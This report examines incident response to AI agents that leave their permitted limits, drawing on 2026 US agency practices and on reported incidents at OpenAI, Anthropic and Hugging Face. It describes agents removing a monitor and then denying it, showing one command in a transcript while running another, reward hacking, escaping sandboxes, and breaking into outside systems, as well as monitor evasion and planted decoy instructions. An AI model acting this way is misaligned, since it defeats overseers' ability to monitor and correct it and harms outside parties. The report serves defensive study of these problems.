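Human intruders with stolen passwords had already weakened this assumption. In guidance published on 16 September 2026, CISA expects intruders to get in and recommends planting decoys for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*. CISA favors honeytokens, which are fake records, passwords or files that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so an alert that someone has opened one is probably real. The October practices use similar decoys, called canaries, to show when an agent has left its permitted area.

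Decoys may work better on AI than on people. The security company Sysdig hid an instruction in a vulnerable system, telling any AI model that read it to repeat a marker. Sysdig's Crystal Morin told Infosecurity Magazine that every AI-driven intruder her team tracked did so, while a human intruder recognized the bait. These were attackers' agents, though, and obeying a planted instruction is different from opening a forbidden file, so a developer's own agents may not be as easy to catch. Even when a decoy exposes an agent, someone still has to stop it.

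### Telling misuse from ordinary work

CISA sometimes tests an organization's defenses with a red team, its own staff playing the attackers. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two such tests. At one organization, the red team took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff noticing. At the other, staff caught and isolated the first attempt. Two organizations are too few to estimate a success rate, but even human intruders can evidently pass for authorized users. CISA says many organizations struggle to detect intruders who use legitimate credentials and a system's own tools, according to TechRadar's *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers*.

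An agent that acts against its operators is hard to detect because it is an authorized user. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* explains that standard security rules react to unusual volume, unusual speed or known attack patterns, but an agent can exceed its task without any of these. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent opens 400 patient records every morning to plan appointments. If it opens the same 400 one afternoon to compile a list nobody asked for, the server logs may show nothing unusual.

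Unusually fast activity is a useful warning sign mainly for the victims of an attack. Criminals' agent tools currently favor speed over stealth, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), and CISA advises organizations to look for bursts of automated activity. A small hospital would probably notice such a burst, but it would stand out less to a developer that runs thousands of agents and sees bursts every day.

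An SC Media article recommends keeping a register of each agent's expected behavior and comparing it with what the agent does. Rules that are too narrow will miss new kinds of failure, and overly broad ones will produce more false alarms than staff can handle. The article advises sending this information to the security tools an organization already has, because a separate system would become "a second console nobody watches". On this view, operators need to extend those tools, which hold the login records and other evidence they will want to compare with the agent's actions.

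### Isolating one machine

The hospital's team contained its intruder by taking two computers off the network. But participants at NIST's workshop in May 2026 concluded that isolating a single computer may not prevent further unauthorized activity by an AI agent, because an agent can use several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov.

Suppose an agent's model runs in a data center in Ohio, and the program that directs it runs on an engineer's workstation in California. The agent uses accounts at a storage company and a code-sharing site. Disconnecting the workstation might leave a job running at the storage company, and other copies of the agent might have access to the same accounts.

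Workshop participants discussed "authorization-scoped containment" as an alternative, in which responders would withdraw the agent's permissions in every service it can use, wherever its software is running. The workshop report lists this among the areas that need more attention, so it is a direction for future work rather than a finished procedure.

The evidence is expert opinion from a NIST workshop of talks, a panel and group discussions. The speakers included the heads of incident response teams at CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services, and a Hugging Face representative joined the panel on agents two months before the attack on his company. These experts know the work well, but the workshop did not measure how often an agent continues operating after responders isolate a machine.

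Human intruders also spread between machines, which is why the hospital's team had to look for a third infected computer. An AI agent's operator has one advantage, because it created the agent's accounts and can list them in advance. The list may be incomplete if the agent has since created more accounts, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Protecting the responders' own tools

Skilled human intruders delete logs and switch off security software, so careful organizations keep a copy of their logs on a separate system. An AI agent may be able to interfere with logs and security software more easily than a human intruder, because changing the operator's software can be part of its job. One of OpenAI's agents removed a monitor while copying part of a software system.

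A TechRadar contributor recommends relying on records the agent does not write and checking the agent's own account against them. For example, if an agent uploads a file to a storage company, the company makes its own log of the upload. This is a good way to find out what happened, but the operator may have to ask several companies for their logs, which can take longer than the incident itself.

### What the operator can do that a victim cannot

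An operator may notice its own agent's misbehavior later than a victim would notice an intruder, but it can stop the agent more completely. A victim cannot switch off an intruder's computer, and an intruder who is blocked can return from another address. An operator can shut down every computer running the agent's model, which prevents the agent from doing anything new, whatever passwords it holds. The operator doesn't need a court order to do this, or anyone else's help if it owns the machines. The shutdown works only if the model runs nowhere else and the agent has not left behind programs that run without it.

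The operator can also inspect the agent's instructions, a record of its commands and often its written reasoning, and can run the same model again on a copy of the task. Responders to an ordinary break-in usually lack such detailed evidence about the attacker. The operator can use these records to search for other copies of the agent that have done the same thing. The evidence is less reliable for explaining why the agent acted as it did, since an agent may disguise its actions and the model may behave differently on the next run.

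The operator also chooses the agent's tools and where it works. Testing the agent on machines that hold nothing valuable gives it less to damage if something goes wrong.

Stopping a test also disrupts fewer people than stopping a working service. In the Help Net Security article, Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. A hospital needs that time because patients depend on its servers. A developer's test usually has no customers, so the developer should be able to decide faster. But OpenAI took hours to begin stopping its test on 19 July.

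These advantages are smaller when the operator is a vendor's customer. A hospital that rents a scheduling agent, for example, may own neither the hardware nor the model. It can disable the agent's accounts on its own systems and call the vendor, but the workshop participants warned that vendors and cloud companies may control the technical records and the means of repair. They wanted contracts to guarantee access to both.

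Microsoft, which sells AI services, argues that most fundamentals of incident response, including containing the incident first, still apply to AI. It adds that AI leaves less time to respond and requires skills and data that many teams are still developing. That seems right for an operator with full control of the agent, as long as responders contain every copy of the agent, not just one computer.

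### The October practices on access, monitoring and shutdown

Four of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA deal with detecting and stopping an agent. The agencies describe them in general terms and leave the engineering to each operator.

Practice 1 covers technical controls. Operators should give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires, which limits the damage it can do if it goes beyond that task. They should also state the limits in the agent's instructions. Staff are likely to grant too much access, because nobody knows in advance what a long task will require and they don't want the agent to stall. Too little access can also cause trouble, as it did when OpenAI's agents lacked files for their tasks.

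The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the operator discards after one run. This prevents one agent from leaving anything behind for the next, but it helps less if all the runs share another service, as OpenAI's did.

Where an agent needs the internet, the operator should send its traffic through a monitored gateway and, where possible, allow only addresses on an approved list. Staff can then watch the traffic and cut the connection at a single point. But the gateway is software and may have flaws, and the agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Even when the gateway records where traffic went, staff may not be able to tell whether the agent's task required it.

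**Monitoring (practice 3).** According to National Law Review, operators should define each agent's boundaries and then watch four layers: the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools), the host computer and the network. Each can reveal something the others miss. For example, a plan may appear in an agent's written reasoning before the agent runs any command, and network monitoring may reveal traffic that was absent from the reasoning.

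The TechRadar contributor objects that the list omits identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act in other companies' services. His company sells security products, but the gap matters for the storage account in the example above, where the login records may be the best evidence. The other likely failure is that staff see an alert and let the test continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

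To protect the monitors, Practice 4 says that agents should have no access to monitoring processes or logs, and that operators should test the monitors by having people and AI systems try to defeat them. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. This practice is hardest to follow where agents write or maintain the operator's software. A developer could require a person to approve any change to a monitor, but an engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day may tire and miss a harmful one.

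**Shutdown (practice 6).** Operators should automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agents accessed. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, since staff can't tell whether an agent is behaving without a working monitor. But monitors also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a full disk, and if each failure stops an expensive training run, staff will be tempted to relax the rule.

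A shutdown can also miss a version of the model, as OpenAI's did in July.

Revoking credentials covers only those "under the organization's control", as the TechRadar contributor points out. If an agent has stolen a freight company's password, only the freight company can cancel it. Stopping the agent's program doesn't cancel its access tokens. A token is a digital pass that a service issues after a login, and it may stay valid for hours or months.

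ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew on established cyber guidance and on CAISSI's experience running secure tests of advanced models. This is a reasonable basis for advice, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone has measured how well the practices work together against an agent that has already deviated from its assigned task.

### The same alert with two causes

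Suppose a developer is testing 300 copies of an agent that repairs faults in practice software, and an alert shows that the account used for the test has opened a file of passwords for the company's payroll system. A thief could have stolen the account's access key from an engineer's laptop, or one of the copies could have opened the file without being told to.

| Minutes | If a thief is responsible | If an agent is responsible | What differs |
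|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Confirm the alert using logs on a separate system | Do the same, and read the agent's instructions | The instructions help show whether the agent broke a limit |
| 10–20 | Disable the account and isolate the machine the thief used | Pause all 300 copies and disable the account | Every copy stops, including those that did nothing wrong |
| 20–35 | Search other machines for the thief's address and programs | Search the other copies' records for similar actions, and pause other tests that use the model | The search covers everything running the same model |
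| 35–50 | Replace every password in the file and cancel the account's tokens | Do the same for every account the copies could use | More accounts to check |
| 50–60 | Watch for the thief's return from another address | Check from a separate system that no copy is running and the monitors work | The operator may be able to confirm that the agent has stopped |

For the first few minutes, the on-call responder can't tell whether the AI agent or a thief is using the account. She can still pause the test and disable the account, because the developer can reverse both steps. If the culprit is a thief, the company has lost a few hours of testing. If she assumes a thief and isolates one machine when the culprit is an agent, the agent's other copies will continue the same task and may also look for passwords. If she assumes an agent, a thief with a second stolen account could keep working while she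 reads transcripts.

Incident response teams sometimes delay locking out a human intruder so they can learn where else the intruder has been. An intruder who notices the response may hide or destroy evidence. An AI developer has less reason to wait when it can pause every copy of the agent at once and already holds most of the records.

The responder may be technically able to stop the test but not authorized to do so. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which an analyst detects an intruder but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, while the person responsible for the service wants more information about the consequences. A similar discussion at 2 a.m. could take the whole hour.

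Under practice 1, operators should write a policy that matches responses to defined scenarios and build systems to enforce it automatically. The developer could set a rule in advance that pauses all copies of the agent if any of them accesses a password file outside the test. The on-call responder would then decide only whether to resume. The same rule would be dangerous for an agent that schedules a hospital's operations, unless staff could take over the scheduling by hand.

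### What a visiting federal team could do

A CISA team would probably arrive long after that first hour. The FBI's new cyber strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning partners from days to hours and from hours to minutes, according to FedScoop. The developer could get a call sooner as a result, but the change would not bring specialists on site.

The Action Plan gives little detail about what such specialists would bring. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's May workshop, quotes the plan's reference to fly-away kits but lists no contents, and what an AI kit would contain is unconfirmed. A laptop with tools for examining ordinary servers would help with part of the work, but the developer's harness and monitors may be software that exists nowhere else.

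The team would be most useful for the kinds of work it already does. Help Net Security reports that by November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used agent tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Its staff therefore have experience with fast, automated intrusions, though from the victim's side. At a developer, they could examine login records and network traffic, look for stolen passwords and work out which outside organizations to warn. At a hospital that an agent had attacked, they could do most of their usual work.

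The team could not safely decide what to shut down without knowing the developer's systems. It would not know which of several thousand jobs used the same model, whether a message between two agents was part of their assignment, or which other services depended on the gateway. A wrong guess could leave copies running or erase evidence. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's workshop stressed that responders need visibility into deployed systems and a clear division of responsibilities among vendors and other partners. Even the specialists from METR and Redwood needed days at OpenAI to study the agents' behavior.

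CAISI's staff could help CISA interpret the model's behavior and suggest which records to request, but the developer's engineers would still have to tell them where those records were and how to stop the jobs.

An outside team could check whether the shutdown was complete by comparing the developer's list of stopped jobs with network traffic and bills from cloud companies. A charge for computing after the shutdown would be a reason to look again. To see these records, the team would need the developer's permission or a legal order from another agency.

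The federal government has limited power to stop an AI agent. In a voluntary response, a visiting team would advise while the developer's staff carried out the shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would give the federal government explicit authority to slow or shut down AI models, according to Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*. The bill's status is unconfirmed.

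Developers can make such a visit more useful by preparing for it. The workshop report recommends detailed records of models, agents, infrastructure, identities and outside suppliers. A developer could keep a short version for visitors, naming the people who can stop each service at night and including a read-only login for the logs. The developer's on-call responder would also need most of this information before any visitors arrived.

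## Preserving evidence, removing the cause and restarting

Once an AI agent has stopped, its operator has to find out what it did, remove the cause and decide whether to run it again. After an ordinary break-in, handlers find out how the intruder got in, close that route and reconnect the machines. But part of the cause of a control incident may be in the model itself, and nobody has a reliable way to show that that part is gone.

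### What investigators need

Practice 5 of the October practices covers evidence. According to National Law Review, operators should keep the model's weights, its checkpoints (copies saved during training), the agent's environment, and the sandbox and network logs, to the extent an investigation needs them. They should also keep records of actions the controls rejected, since a blocked attempt can show what the agent was trying to reach. The logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's commands and written reasoning.

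Preserving the exact weights matters because companies often replace their models, and a test of this month's version is poor evidence of how last month's behaved. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent emails patient names to an outside laboratory. The hospital can save the agent's instructions and its own server logs, but only the vendor can save the model. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor, in their first call, to keep the model version the agent was using.

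The records of the July attack on Hugging Face had several gaps, even though OpenAI gave the outside reviewers about 1,300 transcripts. METR reports that the transcripts had no time stamps for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times. Many transcripts were missing some activity, partly because resetting the agents' containers had wiped recent records. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to the machines that ran it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but couldn't rule it out.

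Good containment can also destroy evidence. An operator that uses single-use machines, as the agencies recommend, has to copy the logs elsewhere before discarding each machine. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that an agent the UK AI Security Institute was testing created a false account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that GitHub suspended the account and helped the institute remove what the agent had left behind. In such a case, the operator should ask for a copy of the material before anyone deletes it.

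A victim's logs show what an agent's commands actually did. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face used its own logs to establish that the agents could have changed its private source code, and that it found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI's transcripts would have been weaker evidence, because a command can fail or have effects that the agent never sees. An operator that warns a victim should therefore also ask it to save its logs.

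Transcripts kept as evidence may contain patient names or trade secrets, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to reconcile keeping them with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident. Microsoft notes that privacy-protecting default settings can leave investigators with less evidence. MeriTalk reported that NIST may update SP 800-92, its log management guide, to cover AI models and forensic evidence.

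### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

Engineers can often reproduce a failure in ordinary software by repeating the steps that led to it. This is less reliable with an AI model, which usually generates each word partly at random. A small difference early in a run can lead to a different plan.

Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox in one run out of 200. Investigators who repeat the task 100 times have a 61% chance (0.995^100) of never seeing it happen. They would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Even 600 clean runs would only suggest that the true rate is probably below one in 200, and a rate just below that would still mean thousands of incidents for a developer that starts millions of runs.

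An agent's environment also changes. In July, the agents influenced each other through the message board, so one agent repeating its task alone would face a different situation. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaws the agents used.

The main model was also unavailable. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access, so neither the reviewers nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it. This kept the model from causing more harm but also prevented experiments that might have explained the behavior. A developer could instead let investigators run the preserved model on machines with no network connection.

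Even with full access, investigators may be able to identify only a list of contributing factors rather than a single fault. Microsoft describes the root cause of an AI failure as a probability distribution that depends on the training data and users' inputs, "not a line of code".

### Checking an agent's own account

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can learn a lot from it. METR's reviewers relied on this reasoning to conclude that the agents were trying to understand the program that scored their test. Agents that wanted to falsify their records often openly wrote down their plans, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning. An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might write something different.

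The record of an agent's commands can also be false. The agents at OpenAI developed a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST". The reviewers found only small tests like this one, but they warned that better disguises would be harder to notice.

An agent's answers to questions afterward are weaker evidence still. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra denied removing a monitor, but the code showed that it had. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams explained that Astra had been copying from a reference version without a monitor and took this as a reason to remove the user's. That may explain the removal but not the denial. OpenAI is now developing tests for "motivated reasoning", in which a model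 finds a justification for evading its monitors.

Investigators can use outside logs to confirm or refute an agent's claims about what it did, but its claims about what it knew are harder to check. The UK institute could not establish when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

AI models that help with the investigation need checking too. The transcripts were too long for people to read in six days, so METR's reviewers used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

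Practice 5 therefore calls for people to verify the key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check the analysis. A developer may not want to send secret transcripts to a competitor's model, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

### Removing a flaw and removing a habit

Handlers can check the steps they take to remove an ordinary intruder. In early July OpenAI found that its shared download server would accept a forged administrator pass and return a valid one. After blocking that route, an engineer can send the same forged pass again to confirm that the server refuses it. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software, so that other customers could benefit from a fix.

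Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different flaw. OpenAI had blocked the old route, but the agents still tended to look for a way out when they could not finish a task.

Such a tendency can come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many actions and is rewarded for good results. If a badly designed task rewards cheating, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have both named their training environments as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026). Impossible tasks can also bring out the behavior during tests. In ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack, the developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw.

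A developer can repair a badly designed task, but that does not change a model that has already learned from it. It has three main options, and none is as easy to verify as a software patch:

- **Return to an earlier checkpoint.** This helps only if the behavior had not yet developed, and the same training could teach it again.
- **Train the model further.** Tests can show that the behavior has become rarer, but a few hundred clean runs can't show that it is gone. The model may also have learned to behave differently during tests.
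- **Retire the model.** This is the surest option for that model, but a successor trained on similar tasks may behave the same way.

The available tests can be weak. Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the 2026 incidents. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it still calls the field "unsettled science". Anthropic uses this uncertainty to argue for slower AI development, but its account of the missed warning is fairly credible because the admission goes against its own interest.

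Some security experts would put less emphasis on the model. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they see the incidents mainly as a failure to take basic precautions. On this view, an operator could restart a model with a bad habit as long as the containment holds. The essay agrees that known controls would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but argues that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem.

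This approach is practical because an operator can test a barrier more easily than a model's disposition. But it requires the operator to find the barrier's important flaws before the agents do, which OpenAI failed to do in July. If a model has already escaped once, stronger containment is a much better reason to allow it limited work on isolated machines than to restore its old access.

### What practice 7 requires before a restart

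NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also puts the emphasis on containment. Practice 7 tells operators to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. National Law Review lists the main steps:

1. Rebuild the system from verified copies of the model weights, software and tool settings.
2. Patch or report any flaw that the agent used.
3. Check that monitors, logs, network limits, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work.
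4. Show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and write an after-action report.

A verified copy means something different for a model than for ordinary software. Comparing hashes can show that nobody has altered the weights since the developer saved them, but not how the model will behave, so an exact copy of a model that already behaved badly would pass.

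Operators can replay an incident by feeding the agent's recorded actions through the new controls to see whether they raise an alarm or block anything. Unlike when the agent is run again, the model makes no new choices, so the result is repeatable. But a replay covers only the route the agent took last time. On 7 July, the controls could have passed a replay of the attack on OpenAI's download server, yet agents found another route the next day. Operators should also test variations, such as the same goal with a different tool.

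Practice 7 also calls for "training-safe recovery" after an incident during training. The repair should not reinforce the unwanted behavior or make it harder to detect. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it sending forbidden messages. The model may stop sending them, or it may learn to write messages that the monitor does not detect. Alerts would fall in both cases, so the developer could mistake better concealment for a successful repair.

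The Vanguard USA reported that, under practice 2, operators should start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. This makes senior leaders responsible for the decision, but they may be under pressure to release a model, and the practices let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic made their main recovery decisions of the summer before the agencies published these practices. In August, OpenAI stopped work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Some training and tests met them, but many stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety work. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant for deployment and a longer hold on its largest planned training run.

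OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Anthropic described its pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pauses followed the three break-ins it had disclosed in July.

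| Company | What stopped | How long | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment | Two weeks | After the pause |
| OpenAI, August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI, August | Astra work below the new security requirements | Unconfirmed | Each workload, once it meets them |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | Unconfirmed | When OpenAI is confident in added safeguards |
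| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | No end date given in August | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Its own cyber tests of unreleased models | "Briefly" | By 31 August, with new controls |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most by 31 August |

Anthropic gave the clearest conditions for restarting. Some of its training environments had to wait for a person to review them, and others for an updated classifier, a program that recognizes forbidden behavior. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it, the concern behind training-safe recovery. It did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge whether this works.

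Anthropic added a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts staff during its own cyber tests, and moved high-risk ones to stronger sandboxes, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A review of recent internal tests found that models had exploited several misconfigured sandboxes but had not compromised any outside system. Outside testers must now verify isolation before every test and keep cyber tests offline by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. These rules address the mistake behind the July disclosures, but while outside tests are paused, the public loses one of its few independent checks on unreleased models.

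OpenAI's August condition for Astra was at least partly testable, because someone could check whether a workload was running in the stronger environment. The September requirement to be "confident" was a matter of judgment. The incident that prompted the September pause happened on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. A connection between the restart and the incident is unconfirmed, but the August changes evidently did not contain every agent.

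Fortune reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools should pause the work automatically.

### Who investigates

No outside body had to approve any of these restarts. The study by METR and Redwood Research came closest to an independent check on OpenAI, but its terms left out most of what a decision to restart requires.

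OpenAI invited the reviewers for two days, then asked them back twice. The reviewers first received about 285 selected transcripts, and OpenAI later added a much broader set. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The Indian Express that the reviewers' view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and their review did not cover how the behavior arose in training, how to correct it or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

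The reviewers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They acknowledged that the possibility that a critical report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the study arguably missed the most important parts. He thought the later attack on OpenAI's own network would reveal more about how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

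In late July, just before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR called for independent investigations to trace misbehavior to specific training runs and assess whether the planned repairs would work. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The federal government once had a standing body for investigating major cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and DHS launched it the next year. Its members came from federal agencies, including CISA, the NSA and the FBI, and from private companies. The board was supposed to meet after any incident serious enough for a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could also convene it at other times.

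Such a body can press a company to correct its account of an incident, as the board did with Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had published a likely cause and later told the board that this account was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only after the board had asked repeatedly. A reviewer who depends on a company's invitation may find it harder to keep asking.

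The board was more independent of the companies it investigated than METR was of OpenAI, because Microsoft did not choose the board's questions. But the board could not subpoena records, so it relied on cooperation, as METR did. Some members worked in the industry they were reviewing, which would be a greater problem in AI because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

The board also depended on the administration. In January 2025, DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board's, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Whether DHS has appointed new members is unconfirmed.

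A restored board could investigate a control incident, but it would need legal power to obtain transcripts and weights, protection from dismissal during a case, and staff who could test a preserved model on isolated machines. Without such staff, it would have to rely on the developer's own tests to judge whether the cause was gone.

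## Choosing between the cyber model and other response models

NIST has to decide how much of the cyber approach to keep as it updates SP 800-61 for AI. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part A would apply the existing cyber approach to AI systems. Part B is harder, because there may be no attacker to remove or computer to repair. Other fields, such as insider threat programs, air accident investigation and emergency management, have more experience with such problems.

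### What the two parts would cover

The split comes from two categories that Raunak and Cihon proposed when introducing the subject at NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026. In one, AI is the object of an attack, as when someone steals a model or poisons its training data. In the other, AI is the subject, and its use or failure causes harm. Their examples of harm include a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon, a model encouraging a user's delusions, and reward hacking.

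These examples require different responses. A company can close the criminal's account and call the police. If a hospital's model invents a drug dose, staff have to correct the patient's record and check whether other patients received the same advice. If an agent leaves its sandbox, the operator has to stop every copy. Part B would therefore need several procedures within one document.

Raunak and Cihon's working definition for the second category also requires that the AI "caused harm". A control incident requires only a breached limit, so an agent that turns off its monitor and then does nothing else might fit neither part. NIST could fix this by using the definition of a control incident it published in October, five months after the workshop. The October practices focus on training and evaluation, and NIST plans to deal with AI agents more broadly in later phases, according to TechRadar's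 contributor.

Responders may also not know at first which part to open, so both parts would need the same opening steps.

NIST's choice could have legal effects, even though the guide is voluntary for companies. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and expect insurers and federal buyers to adopt it. If Part A came out years before Part B, a company could follow all the published guidance and still have no plan for an agent that malfunctions. The road map sets no deadline for either part.

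### The workshop's warning

NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November. According to MeriTalk, the report warns that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organizations apply them to AI, and calls updating them a priority.

More than 400 people took part in the workshop, which gathered informed opinions but did not measure how well any response plan performs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the report as reflecting "stakeholder insights". To measure performance, NIST would have to give several teams the same simulated incident and different plans, then compare how long each team took to stop the agent and how much each team missed.

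The speakers disagreed about how serious the problem is, according to the summaries of their talks in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, said that responding to AI incidents was "not a new discipline" and that teams can use the same planning cycle for new assets and new kinds of failure. James Perry, CrowdStrike's head of incident response, argued that existing methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which may exist only briefly and often keeps no logs.

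Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, said the life cycle still applies to AI but has a weak point in each phase. He rejected both the view that existing plans are enough and the view that AI requires a new model. His points about detection and containment match the workshop's findings on monitoring and permissions. He also said that recovery should produce evidence for the people who govern the system as well as repaired software, and that forensics fails unless the team has already saved what it needs to reproduce an incident.

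RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) makes the argument more bluntly, saying that existing plans assume a human adversary. It adds little independent support because Lambros publishes a newsletter under the RockCyber name.

Even the critics among these speakers wanted to adapt the cyber life cycle, which is some evidence for keeping it. But all three work for companies that sell security or cloud services, and the program listed no air accident investigator or public emergency manager. A different group of experts might have seen other weaknesses.

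### The case for extending the cyber approach

The best practical argument for the cyber model is that cyber response already exists. Many organizations have staff on call at night, contracts with outside responders and procedures for preserving evidence. They know how to reach the FBI and CISA, and federal law protects some of what they share. A new discipline would need years to build these arrangements, and companies are already using AI agents. In its slides for NIST's workshop, the Frontier Model Forum similarly advises using institutions' existing strengths for incident response.

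Most of the industry seems to agree that existing frameworks should be extended and that a parallel one should not be built. Wallsten and Lam found that this was the most common position in the more than 80 substantive comments NIST received in March 2026 on how to secure AI agents. Amazon, Microsoft and the Georgetown center CSET were among those that took it. Many of the commenters sell products built around the existing frameworks or would have to pay to comply with new ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would seem from the number of comments. The comments also dealt with security in general, and only a small part of them was about response.

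In the October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA list ten measures under Practice 1, which covers technical controls. Nine of them cite existing NIST cybersecurity guidance. The exception, that operators should give agents clear instructions about their task and its limits, has no close equivalent in ordinary software. The citations show that the agencies could extend existing guidance to cover the nine measures, but are not evidence that the measures will work.

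The incidents also support the cyber approach. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and exploited software flaws at Hugging Face, which removed them with ordinary methods. Nelson, a co-author of SP 800-61, asked the workshop which incidents would justify new guidance and pointed out that in some incidents, only the attacker uses AI. A hospital that receives a forged email written by an AI model can respond as it would to any other forged email and does not need Part B.

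However, the known incidents may overstate how often agents behave like intruders. Several of the best-known cases came from tests in which developers had asked agents to hack. A purchasing or scheduling agent may fail in other ways, and its operator may never notice or publish the failure. NIST's program quotes Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, as saying that incidents in isolation offer little insight into how likely they are to recur.

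Preparation can extend the cyber approach further. Saul (2026) recommends that teams list the accounts and keys an AI system uses, map its data, record how it fails, and decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking a working service. A cyber team could do all of this with help from the engineers who built the system, though Saul says such engineers may never have taken part in an incident response.

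### The case against

One objection is that cyber response repairs computers, but an AI agent can also do harm that such repairs would not undo. When an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police, restoring a server would not have withdrawn it. Someone had to tell the police the tip was false before an officer acted on it. Anthropic discovered the tip so late that a correction might have been useless.

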